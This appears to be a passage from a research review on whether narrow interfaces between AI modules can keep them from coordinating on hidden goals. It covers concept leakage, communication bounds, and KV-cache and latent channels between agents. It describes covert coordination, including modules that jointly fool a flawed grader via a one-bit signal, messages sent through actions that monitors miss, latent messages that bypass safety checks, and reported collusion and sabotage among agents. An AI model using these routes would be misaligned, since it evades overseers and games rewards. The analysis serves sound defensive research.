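Their results for PartImageNet show leakage without any estimate of mutual information. The dataset has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which name visible parts of objects. A predictor given the true concepts had an accuracy of about 12%. The hard models reached 9–10% and the soft ones 71–75%, even though all six predicted at least 98% of the concepts correctly. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from other information. One soft model, the minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues, reached 72%, so its penalty on excess information was too weak at this setting to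 stop the leak.

Alshami and colleagues also measure purity by how much better each true concept matches its best unit than its second-best. They add up CTL, impurity and the share of a concept's evidence that lies outside the right part of the image, and call the total intervention risk. Soft models were generally more accurate but had a higher risk. The components matter more than the total, since a hard model with almost no leakage can still rely on evidence from the wrong part of the image.

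A low CTL can also mean that the model hardly uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The concepts describe body parts, but they cover only six of the ten foot shapes in the test.

A second test needs no estimate of mutual information. Whenever a person would have corrected a concept, the test substitutes the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. This doesn't change the model's yes-or-no answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from replacing the original output. The table compares an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model, ProbCBM (which represents each concept as a random vector) and ECBM (an energy-based model). The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts were replaced.

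| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the robot's type directly from the image, so the information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. CTL and ICL measure only the concept outputs, so they can't detect this side channel and show almost no leakage. An overseer has to check that there is no other path to the answer before drawing conclusions from a low score.

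The ordinary CBM shows the opposite pattern. Its CTL is above zero, yet rounding its answers did not hurt performance. Its predictor was trained on true yes/no values and evidently did not use the extra information in the units. As with agents whose messages are ignored by other agents, information can be present without affecting the model's prediction, although another module could still learn to use it. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between the models may not be reliable.

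The test with rounded answers also explains why corrections can lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues trained label-free CBMs, which learn their concepts from CLIP's similarity scores instead of human labels. Replacing the concept values with true values lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points, depending on the concept list. Replacing them with the model's own rounded answers lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Most of the loss therefore came from erasing the hidden information, regardless of which value replaced it.

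### Shuffled concept labels

Park's test with shuffled concept labels also avoids estimating mutual information. Each image received another image's complete list of labels, so any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. The shuffling did not change how common the concepts were or how strongly they correlated with each other.

On CIFAR-100, the hard models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while the label-free CBM, which uses continuous scores, stayed as accurate as before. A stochastic CBM, which draws its yes/no values from correlated scores, reached 5.0% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing, though this varied between runs.

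The label-free model adds a layer of 892 concept scores to a frozen image network. As in the experiments with random concepts, that many scores can preserve most of the network's features, whatever the concepts are named. The method normally filters out concepts the network can't predict well. Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed every shuffled concept. However, the filter wouldn't stop real concepts from carrying the same extra information.

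The effects of correcting concepts in the models trained on the correct labels fit this explanation. After 50 concepts were corrected, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the ordinary hard model's rose from 62.0% to 64.0%.

Shuffling requires training a new model, so it tests a design and training method, not the network someone plans to use. Testing that network requires a check that doesn't change its weights, such as rounding its concept values.

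## How few bits modules need to pursue a goal together

The minimum number of bits two modules must exchange to pursue a goal together depends on what information they need to share. An overseer who could measure exactly how many bits pass between them would still need to know this minimum to judge whether the number is low enough to stop them. Computer scientists and control theorists have worked out the minimum for particular tasks, and it ranges from a single bit to as many bits as the modules' inputs contain.

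### Equal strings and overlapping sets

Yao founded the study of communication complexity with *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). Two parties each hold an input that the other can't see, and they want to compute a function of both inputs. They agree on a procedure in advance and then exchange bits. The function's communication complexity is the number of bits that the best procedure needs in the worst case. Yao's example is whether the sum of two whole numbers is odd. One bit is enough, however long the numbers are, because the second party only needs to know whether the first number is odd.

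Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), prove that two parties who each hold a string of n bits must exchange at least n bits to check whether their strings are equal, unless they use randomness. Suppose the parties exchanged the same bits when both held the string x as when both held a different string y. Each party's messages depend only on its own string and the bits exchanged so far, so if one party held x and the other held y, they would exchange those same bits again and wrongly conclude that their strings were equal. Each of the 2^n strings therefore needs its own exchange. Since c bits allow only 2^c different exchanges, c must be at least n.

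The parties need far fewer bits if they share a random string. They use it to select some positions, and the first party sends one bit indicating whether its string has an odd number of ones there. Take 1011 and 1001, which differ only in the third position. If the selection includes that position, the two parties get different results and know that their strings differ. If not, they get the same result and miss the difference. With a new random selection for each bit, the parties miss a difference between any two unequal strings half of the time with one bit, a quarter of the time with two, and about once in a million with 20. Two modules could check with 20 bits that they hold the same million-bit plan.

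Modules that trained together can share randomness without sending any bits, since both can store the same random strings in their weights. A fixed set of strings always fails on the same pairs of inputs, but such pairs are rare. Parties that want fresh randomness each time can agree on a long list of random strings beforehand, and then one party picks a string at random and sends its position in the list. Testing whether two n-bit inputs are equal then takes a total number of bits proportional to log n, as *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) notes.

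Randomness helps much less in determining whether two sets overlap. Suppose two modules each have a list of free hours and must determine whether any hour is on both lists. With n possible hours, this takes at least n bits without randomness. The proof resembles the one for equality, but uses pairs of lists in which each hour is on exactly one list. With shared randomness and a small chance of error, the number of bits still grows in proportion to n, according to *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021).

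Small sets are an exception. Håstad and Wigderson found a procedure for sets of k items that uses a number of bits proportional to k, whatever the value of n. As *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes it, both parties know the same long list of random sets, and one party sends the position of the first set that contains all of its items. If a random set includes each item with probability ½, it contains k given items with probability 2^−k, so the position takes about k bits. The other party can then discard its items outside that random set, which are about half of them if the two parties' sets don't overlap. The parties take turns, and each message is shorter than the last.

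| Question | Bits without randomness | Bits with shared randomness and a small error |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of two numbers odd? | 1 | 1 |
| Are two n-bit strings equal? | at least n | a constant, such as 20 |
| Do two sets drawn from n items overlap? | at least n | proportional to n |

Allowing replies can also reduce the number of bits needed. In one problem from Roughgarden's notes, two parties know the same network of n points. One holds a group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other holds a group with no connections between them. They must find out whether any point belongs to both groups. If only one party can send, it needs a number of bits proportional to n. If both can send, one of them names a point in each round, which halves the part of the network still in question, so the total is proportional to (log n)². Making an interface one-way can therefore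 rule out some joint computations without making it narrower.

These lower bounds are useful to an overseer because they hold no matter how much computing power the modules have. But they apply to procedures that must work for every possible input. If the modules' free hours usually follow a regular pattern, a few bits may be enough for nearly all the cases that occur.

### Keeping an unstable system under control

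Many goals require continual correction instead of a single answer. Suppose one module observes a system, another acts on it, and the system drifts away from its target unless corrected. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum number of bits per step that the first module must send the second to keep the system within bounds.

In a linear system, the state is a list of numbers that a fixed matrix multiplies at every step. The sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which the state grows or shrinks in different directions. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the theorem in its usual form. The channel's capacity must exceed

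Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers the unstable eigenvalues λᵢ, those whose size is greater than 1. A system with growth factors of 2, 4 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. The shrinking direction adds nothing because it corrects itself.

*Control Capacity* (2017) explains the formula by writing the state as a binary number. Doubling the state at each step moves every digit one place to the left, so one more digit crosses the binary point. To stop the number from growing, the controller has to cancel that digit, which requires information about whether it is 0 or 1.

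In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) worked out how many messages are needed to stabilize a state that grows by a factor *a* at each step and is randomly disturbed. If the sender chooses from the same number of messages at every step, it needs ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 of them, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. One bit distinguishes two messages, so it is enough for any *a* below 2, which covers many realistic systems.

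Suppose a = 1.5, disturbances are at most 1 in size, and the state starts between −4 and 4. The sender reports only whether the state is positive or negative. If it is positive, multiplying it by a gives a value between 0 and 6. The controller subtracts 3, which leaves the state between −3 and 3. The disturbance can then move it no further than −4 or 4, so the same step can repeat forever.

If the state doubles at each step, one bit per step is not quite enough. Suppose the bit shows that the state is between 0 and 4. Doubling puts it between 0 and 8, subtracting 4 puts it between −4 and 4, and the disturbance widens the range to between −5 and 5. The range then grows by 1 in each direction at every step. Three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits, are enough to keep the range from growing without limit. If the number of possible messages can vary from step to step, an average barely above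 one bit is enough.

Below the minimum, no strategy can keep the state bounded. With M possible messages at each step, the controller can choose between at most M^n sequences of actions in n steps, while differences in the starting state grow by a factor of a^n. Kostina and colleagues prove that the chance of the state ending in any given range is at most a constant times (M/a)^n. With two messages and a state that triples at each step, (M/a)^n is about 0.0003 after 20 steps. The proof holds even if both sides know all the disturbances in advance.

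If the channel carries more than the minimum, interfering with it may not stop the controller. A constant delay doesn't change the number of messages required. If a = 1.5 and the sender can use its one-bit channel only at certain times, control is still possible as long as the channel is available more than about 59% of the time over every long enough stretch.

The controller in this paper also uses a code that an observer could easily misread. Disturbances are occasionally very large, so the sender has to report when the state has left its expected range, but it has no spare symbol for this. At most steps, its bit indicates whether the state is positive or negative, but at scheduled steps it indicates whether the state is still in range. The controller can determine which meaning applies from the messages it has already received, but an observer who sees only a single bit can't.

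*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that when a system has several unstable directions, each adds its own requirement for the channel to meet, even if the channel is noisy. Practical schemes usually need more than the minimum data rate, as the one in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) does, but tailoring a code to the system's matrix can make the gap as small as desired.

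The theorem covers only keeping the state bounded. Holding the state close to a precise target takes more bits. The theorem also assumes that the controller learns about the state only from the messages, so a module with its own sensors may need fewer bits or none.

### Signalling through the system itself

Two controllers can also communicate without any interface between them. Hans Witsenhausen gave the classic example in 1968, when he showed that a nonlinear rule can outperform every linear one in a linear system with normally distributed noise.

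The first controller sees the starting state x₀ exactly and adds a push u₁, for which it pays. The second sees the resulting state only through noise and subtracts u₂ for free. Both want the final state to be near zero:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁, x₂ = x₁ − u₂, cost = 0.04 u₁² + x₂².

Suppose x₀ is normally distributed with standard deviation 5, and the noise has standard deviation 1. If both controllers follow linear rules, the lowest average cost they can reach is about 0.96. One way to reach it is for the first controller to do very little and the second to estimate the state from its noisy reading.

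A different pair of rules has less than half the cost. The first controller pushes every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. The second controller then has to distinguish only two values, which are ten standard deviations apart, so it almost always subtracts the right one and leaves the final state close to zero. The pushes add about 0.40 to the cost on average.

The first controller's push is both an action and a one-bit message. An overseer who monitors only the connections inside the network would miss the message, because it travels through the state of the world. The same could happen whenever one module can observe the effects of another's actions, for example in a shared file or a robot's body. In the robots of Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, each module observes its own joints, so one leg's movements could in principle carry a signal to another leg's module.

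### Twenty bits that select a policy

In communication complexity, the parties agree on their procedure before they receive their inputs, and the bits they use to agree aren't counted. Joint training gives two modules the same advantage. Over millions of examples, it can adjust what one module sends and how the other responds, so that a short message can later trigger a long sequence of coordinated behaviour.

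Suppose training has given two modules the same large set of policies (rules for choosing actions from observations), numbered the same way. Twenty bits can then select one of 2^20 policies, or about a million. If writing out one policy took 10,000 bits, sending it through a 20-bit interface would take 500 uses, but sending its number would take one.

Storing a million unrelated policies of this size would take about 10 billion bits, or roughly 650 million 16-bit weights. Real policies would probably share most of their parts and need much less storage. The 20 bits could also act as 20 separate settings, such as "work quickly" or "avoid the east corridor", which training could teach one at a time.

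A single bit can be enough for modules to pursue a goal together if they need only two policies. For example, a planning module might read a company's messages and a purchasing module might place its orders. Once a day, the planner sends the purchaser one bit labelled "stock is low". Training rewards the pair for a high score. On some days an automatic grader with a known flaw calculates the score, and the planner can tell which days these are. If the score rises when both modules exploit the flaw, training may teach the planner to send "stock is low" on those days and the purchaser to respond with orders that fool the grader. The modules then switch policies together, although the bit carries no information about how to fool the grader.

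The overseer could catch this by comparing the bit with the actual stock, but that would be harder if the planner used the signal only when stock was close to the threshold. If both modules could see which grader was in use, they would need no message.

If the receiver is a mesa-optimizer, the message can specify an objective and the receiver can search for a plan itself, so it doesn't have to store a complete one. For example, a module that has learned to navigate mazes needs two bits to determine which of four objects to look for. It can then plan a route through a maze that neither module saw in training.

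A narrow channel during use doesn't limit how much the modules agreed on during training. Training with continuous error signals can pass far more information across the interface than one message does, and in referential games a single shared reward is enough for agents to settle on a code. Limits on capacity are therefore more reassuring when the modules trained separately, though even then they have some common ground if they learned from the same data or began as copies of the same network.

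### What still has to cross

A shared codebook can't supply facts that only the sender knows. A receiver that gets a 20-bit message can respond to any given observation of its own in at most 2^20 ways, however good the codebook is.

For example, the sender might see a map with 100 junctions, where the correct turn at each one, left or right, was chosen at random. The receiver can't see the map and gets no feedback on the way, so it lacks 100 bits of information about the route to the exit. With a single 20-bit message, the receiver can follow at most 2^20 different routes, so its chance of taking the right one is at most 2^20/2^100, which is less than one in 10^23. Five such messages would be enough if the receiver could remember them.

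A narrow interface gives the overseer a guarantee against some kinds of joint plan. Two modules can't use it to work out a detailed response to a new situation if each sees only part of the situation and the right response depends on many details from both parts. To split a search between them, the modules would also have to keep exchanging candidate plans and their scores. The guarantee is weakest when one module can see everything relevant, because that module can do the whole search itself and send only the result.

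Some computations also need a wide channel inside a transformer. In a transformer layer, each position in a text collects information from other positions through attention, which computes a weighted average of their vectors. The layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Suppose a text lists one set, then a second set, and ends with a fixed symbol at which the model must answer whether the sets overlap. In a single layer, each head needs only d + 1 numbers from the first list, namely a weighted sum of vectors of length d and the sum of the weights. With h heads and p bits per number, everything the answer can draw from the first list fits in

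h(d + 1)p bits.

A person who held only the first set could calculate these numbers and send them to a person who held the second, who could then finish the layer's calculation. If the layer always answered correctly, the two people could use this method to decide whether their sets overlap, which requires sending at least n bits. With 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16 bits per number, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, so such a layer can't be right for every pair of sets drawn from 100,000 items. The argument works only for a single layer. With two layers, every position in the second list can first collect its own summary of the first list, and together the summaries may hold far more than n bits.

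### Do narrow links keep modules specialised?

These theorems describe what modules can do with a given number of bits, not what training makes them do. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained pairs of modules on a task that requires almost no communication. Each module had 25 neurons and saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, chosen according to whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and the other even. Each module could do its part by recognising its own digit and receiving one bit from the other module that encoded whether the other digit was odd.

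The researchers varied p, the share of the 625 possible connections in each direction that were present. After training, they tested how well a separate network could read each digit from each module, and scaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. A module's specialisation is the score for its own digit minus the score for the other module's digit. A module that recognised its own digit perfectly and knew only whether the other was odd or even could guess the other from five candidates with about 20% accuracy, so its specialisation would be about 0.89.

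Specialisation was weak even in networks that scored as highly modular on a standard measure, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of connections between the modules that remain. Q has a maximum of 0.5 and exceeds 0.4 when p is less than one in nine, which leaves up to 69 connections in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only when the number of connections came close to the minimum. With more connections, each module had probably learned considerably more about the other's digit than the one bit it needed.

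This seems to contradict Kharitonov and colleagues, whose agents usually sent little more information than their task required. One difference is that those agents sent discrete symbols, while each connection in Béna and Goodman's networks carried a real number at several time steps. Cutting a single connection therefore removes a large amount of capacity at once, and even one connection can carry more than one bit.

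Narrow links were only one of several influences on how much the modules specialised. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then helped to predict the other. When both modules saw both digits, their size mattered more than the links between them, and they specialised when they became too small to recognise two digits each.

Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. It then stayed level when the images were unchanging but kept falling when they were noisy, because each time step gave the modules new information to exchange. Measuring specialisation only once, before the modules communicate, would therefore miss most of the exchange. The networks were tiny and the task artificial, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to larger systems.

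Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, made the channel between modules lossy on purpose. Six modules each process part of an image, and a seventh, the head, answers a question about it without seeing the image. Each module has a direction, a list of six numbers with a total length of 1, which changes as the modules exchange information. At every step, module k receives

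(1/6) × Σ m_j ⟨z_j, z_k⟩,

where the sum covers the other six modules, m_j is module j's message of four numbers, and ⟨z_j, z_k⟩ measures how well the directions of j and k agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A module therefore hears only those whose directions overlap with its own.

The model did well on questions about pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. When training had paired each object with only one other, it answered 72.9% of these questions correctly, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best model. On another set of images, it did worse on questions involving three objects, answering 78.9% correctly, compared with 82.9% for a transformer and 87.6% for the best model.

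Accuracy on these three-object questions depended on the width of the channel. It was 56.3% when the researchers cut the directions to two numbers, 73.7% with three, and highest, at 79.1%, with four. With n numbers, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, so two numbers are too few to keep three senders apart. On the questions about new pairs of objects, accuracy was highest with two numbers, and the researchers can't explain why.

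Willems and colleagues credit the model's accuracy on new pairs to its division into modules. The lossy channel doesn't appear to be responsible, because they also trained a version that replaced the shared channel with direct connections and selected which modules to take input from based on the content of the modules' states. It scored 72.5%, practically the same. When they swapped which module held which part of the image in the trained model, accuracy on the new pairs fell to chance.

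The channel was also wide enough to allow coordination. The head receives four numbers at each of eight steps, which is 512 bits if each number takes 16 bits. The questions about pairs need only yes or no answers, so the channel could also carry a 20-bit policy number many times over.

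## Modular designs meant to prevent hidden optimisation, compared with these cases

A 20-bit message can select one of a million policies only if the receiving module has already learned them in training. Proposals for modular AI therefore aim to limit what each module learns as well as what the modules exchange.

Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely when training covers many different situations. A search can find a good action for each new situation, while fixed rules have to be worked out in advance. In their simplified model, training has P bits of optimisation to spend. It spends f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and divides the rest among N situations that each need their own policy. The best x maximises

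(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². The best search size, x, is then N/2 bits, where N is the number of kinds of situation a system handles. A single system for 60 kinds would contain a search of 30 bits, while each of ten modules handling six kinds would contain one of 3 bits. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model rests on questionable assumptions, but it explains why they suggest building many narrow AI services instead of one general system.

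They also think that large capacity, a bias towards simple programs and memory between steps make a learned search more likely. A penalty on computing time should discourage one, though it may also favour modules that pursue an easily computed substitute for the intended goal. Designers could reduce the need for a learned search by hand-coding a search.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that separately developed services with bounded tasks could together do everything people expect of a general AI agent. He accepts that the modules will be opaque inside and puts the controls at their boundaries. Developers choose what information each module receives, how long it keeps it and how much computation it can use. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have", whatever code the modules use. Drexler also expects pressure for efficiency to remove activities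 that use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to a module's task. An overseer could watch which services a module calls, and investigate if a food-production system used one for making neurotoxins.

Drexler considers collusion between modules fragile. It becomes harder when there are many modules with different knowledge and histories, when some check the others' work, and when each answers a single question and keeps no memory of it. He says such measures reduce the control problem but don't solve it.

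### Agents that exchange text or vectors

Many current systems consist of several language models that write to each other. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes groups of agents that split a goal into tasks, claim work from a shared list and message each other directly. In one case, 16 Claude agents built a 100,000-line C compiler.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Collusion and sabotage also occurred in the experiments, so dividing a system into agents doesn't by itself prevent unwanted coordination.

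Agent teams often lack the conditions that Drexler relies on, because the agents may be copies of one model, share files and work together for long periods. A language model also has broad knowledge, so giving it a narrow task no longer limits what it knows. Drexler did anticipate modules with broad knowledge, such as translators, and argued that training them for one task would keep their behaviour bounded. Some developers may also want fewer modules. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises on when to use fewer subagents and how to move their work into the main agent.

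Other systems let language models exchange internal vectors instead of text, which can save the time the sender spends writing and the receiver spends reading. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 such methods. A token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes up about 131,000. Some methods send a key-value (KV) cache, the vectors that a transformer stores at every layer so that it can use earlier tokens when processing later ones. With 32 layers and 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer, the cache takes up about a million bits per token.

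People can't read these messages directly. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which introduced one method of sending them, acknowledges a theoretical risk that the messages could bypass language-based safety mechanisms. Where auditing matters, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the vectors and binding the two together. This resembles a concept model with free units. A cryptographic signature could prove that the vectors arrived unchanged, but not that the statement describes them.

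*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trained vector channels for particular tasks, and first attempts to reuse one on different tasks had no detectable benefit. The paper proposes trying such channels between coding agents that are deliberately shown different parts of a project. If a designer had divided the information for safety, the channel could undo that division.

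### The safety argument

The argument for narrow interfaces can be written as four premises:

1. The interface carries few bits.
2. Those bits carry only what the labels say.
3. Two modules need more than that to pursue a hidden goal together.
4. An overseer can check all of this.

A designer can make the first premise hold by allowing only a fixed number of possible messages, as with rounded concepts or discrete symbols. Soft concepts, images and KV caches have far more capacity than their stated content needs. Even if each use is limited, the limit on total information grows with the number of uses that a receiver can remember.

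The second premise has the most evidence against it. Irrelevant concepts revealed whether digits were odd, maps contained hidden photographs, and translation networks changed the meanings of English words. The best evidence for it comes from hard concept models, whose accuracy fell to chance when Park shuffled their concept labels.

Drexler's point about missing information doesn't depend on this premise. Every encoder that leaked had received the leaked information in its input. A unit for leg colour that received only the pixels of the leg could reveal only what the leg already suggested about the wings. His point about efficiency is less helpful here, because an encoder needs almost no extra resources to produce small differences between soft values, and CycleGAN's hidden signal improved its training score.

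The third premise holds for plans that depend on many details only the sender knows, but it fails when a few bits can select a policy that both modules already have, or when one module can signal to the other through its actions.

Checking how much information passes through an interface is easiest when the design limits capacity, since samples can certify only small amounts. Reading what that information contains is harder. Denamganaï tested two alternatives to natural language autoencoders on true and altered accounts of conversations. A judge gained 19% from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and at most 7% from the logit lens, which lists the words that an activation most strongly promotes. Reading the full conversation helped the judge far more than either tool.

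### Comparing the interfaces

Some of these interfaces have no labels. For those, the last column gives what the messages turned out to contain.

| Interface | Both sides trained together? | What limited capacity | What fixed the meaning | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts, sequential training | No | Numerical precision | Concept labels | Whether a digit was odd |
| Soft concepts, joint training | Yes | Numerical precision | Concept labels | A concept missing from the list |
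| Hard concepts, independent training | No | One bit per concept | Concept labels | At most, the pattern of the encoder's mistakes |
| Concept vectors and free units | Yes | Number and precision of units | Labels for part of the layer | Missing concepts, image noise, backgrounds |
| Noisy concept units with a penalty on excess information | Yes | Fixed noise and the penalty | Concept labels and the penalty | Nothing measurable on simple images at the highest setting, much more on varied ones |
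| Codebooks in the speech codec Mimi | Yes | Size and number of codebooks | For the first codebook, imitation of a speech model | Speech sounds in the "acoustic" codebooks |
| CycleGAN's maps | Yes | 8-bit pixels | A network that judged realism | Details of the original photograph |
| Invented symbols | Yes | Number of symbols and message length | Only the agents' convention | No labels; the symbols also distinguished pure noise |
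| English between translation networks | Yes, after separate training | Vocabulary and length | Earlier training, plus rewards in some versions | Private word meanings, such as "punk" for "child" |
| Natural language autoencoders | Yes, after a warm start | About 500 tokens | The warm start and a penalty for departing from it | Clues in false details |
| KV caches between copies of a model | No | Size of the cache | The copies' shared weights | No labels; the sender's private facts |

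Leakage can occur without joint training, as the first row shows. It can also occur when messages are discrete, as it did between the translation networks, which exchanged ordinary words.

### Design measures and their costs

Training the sender and receiver separately keeps the receiver from learning the sender's quirks. With the full list of bird concepts, this reduced accuracy by about four percentage points compared with joint training. With only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent model was about 26 percentage points less accurate than the hybrid.

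Blocking gradients at the interface is a weaker form of separation. Training uses gradients to work out how to change each weight to reduce the loss, so blocking them stops the receiver's errors from changing the sender. Sequential concept models already work this way, but the parity test shows that their receivers can still use information that the encoder happens to reveal. Even with gradients blocked, a shared reward can lead the sender and receiver to develop a code, since agents in referential games learn codes from reward alone.

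A preliminary experiment gives a higher estimate of the accuracy lost by training sequentially rather than jointly. The experimenter trained concept models on the bird photographs, using each photograph's own attribute labels instead of the majority vote for its species. Sequential models identified the species correctly about 40% of the time, and joint models about 70%.

The experiment also tested a sequential model's predictor on the outputs of jointly trained encoders. It was more accurate on these than on its own encoder's outputs, although it had never trained on them. The joint encoders had apparently learned to switch concepts on and off in ways that suited the existing predictor. Freezing a receiver while its sender trains may therefore fail to keep hidden information out.

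Rounding combined with noise gives a firm limit on capacity. Suppose a network rounds 112 concepts to yes or no and then flips each one with a probability of 10%. The capacity of each concept falls from 1 bit to

1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits,

or about 59 bits in total. The noise has to be independent of both modules and has to continue after training. It damages the labelled content as well as any hidden content, since about 11 concepts per photograph would now be flipped. Rounding alone costs almost no accuracy when the concept list is good, but it can cost more than 60 percentage points when the concepts say little about the class. Foerster and colleagues used noise in training and rounding afterwards, so their results don't show what both together would cost.

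### Replacing the messages

An overseer can also replace a message with one produced independently of the sender's current input. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, did this with KV caches passed between copies of the same language model. In one test, the sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Receivers running Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23–25% with a cache from a sender that had seen irrelevant pairs, which is about chance.

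The receivers also followed misleading messages. When they received the cache from a different question, about 64% of their answers matched that question's label.

On standard benchmarks, the receiver can usually solve the problem alone. Swapping in a cache from a different problem changed the accuracy of Qwen3 models by less than 2.8 percentage points on school maths and science questions. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver must have benefited from something the caches had in common, not from information about the particular question.

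Replacing messages in this way therefore does little harm to performance mainly where the receiver doesn't need them. It also leaves in place any signal that the sender puts into every message, such as a persistent goal, because a message from another problem would contain it too.

The replacement has to preserve the stated content if a useful channel is to keep working. A designer could have a second, separately trained model read the same input and write its own message. Correcting every concept in a concept model is a similar test, because it keeps the stated content and removes the rest. In the experiment with individual bird marks, this correction cut the joint models' accuracy from about 70% to about 15%. Independent models given the correct concepts reached about 50%, so most of the joint models' loss came from their reliance on hidden information.

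### Swapping partners between training runs

If each pair of modules develops its own hidden code, the code should stop working when one module is replaced with one trained separately. The same experiment tested this with two jointly trained models. Each predictor could recover most of the hidden information from the other model's encoder without having trained with it. Accuracy barely changed when the experimenter began swapping encoders during training.

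The two models had started from the same pretrained image network, and only their concept and species layers had different random starting weights. The codes differed much more when the models weighted the concept loss very differently. They also differed when the whole networks started from random weights, but those networks were so inaccurate that the comparison is uncertain.

Training one predictor with two different encoders didn't help either. The resulting models had the same trade-off between accuracy and response to corrections as models with one encoder. A small network could identify with 82–98% accuracy which encoder had produced a list of concept values, so the predictor could have learned a separate code for each encoder. Swapping partners barely reduced accuracy here, but it also removed little hidden information. It would probably work better with partners that don't share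 a pretrained network.

### Leaked information and leaked goals

Defenders of modular designs can reply that none of these experiments found a leaked goal. The networks leaked a digit's parity, the dots on a roof or a missing concept. A search split across two modules would have to pass candidate plans and their scores between them.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training usually improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a complicated algorithm only if performance rises fairly steadily along the way. Half of a shared search may bring no benefit on its own, and a narrow interface makes the other half harder to learn. The parity test weakens this argument somewhat, because the receiver learned to read differences that the encoder already produced. But those differences described an image, and nothing suggests that a module would accidentally leak information about its plans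 in the same way.

An overseer can also test a leaky interface by rounding the values or swapping the messages and seeing whether the answers change. In the experiment with individual bird marks, joint training changed the outputs most for concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present. The labels of such concepts carry little information, so an overseer would know to check these concepts first.

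This is a good reason to keep partial barriers, but weak evidence that they are enough. Most of the experiments used small networks trained to classify images, translate or play simple games, and nobody looked for goals in them. A barrier between modules also doesn't stop one module from running a search. Drexler's limits on information could restrict the facts available to such a search, but they are hard to apply to a language model that already contains most of the information the search would need.
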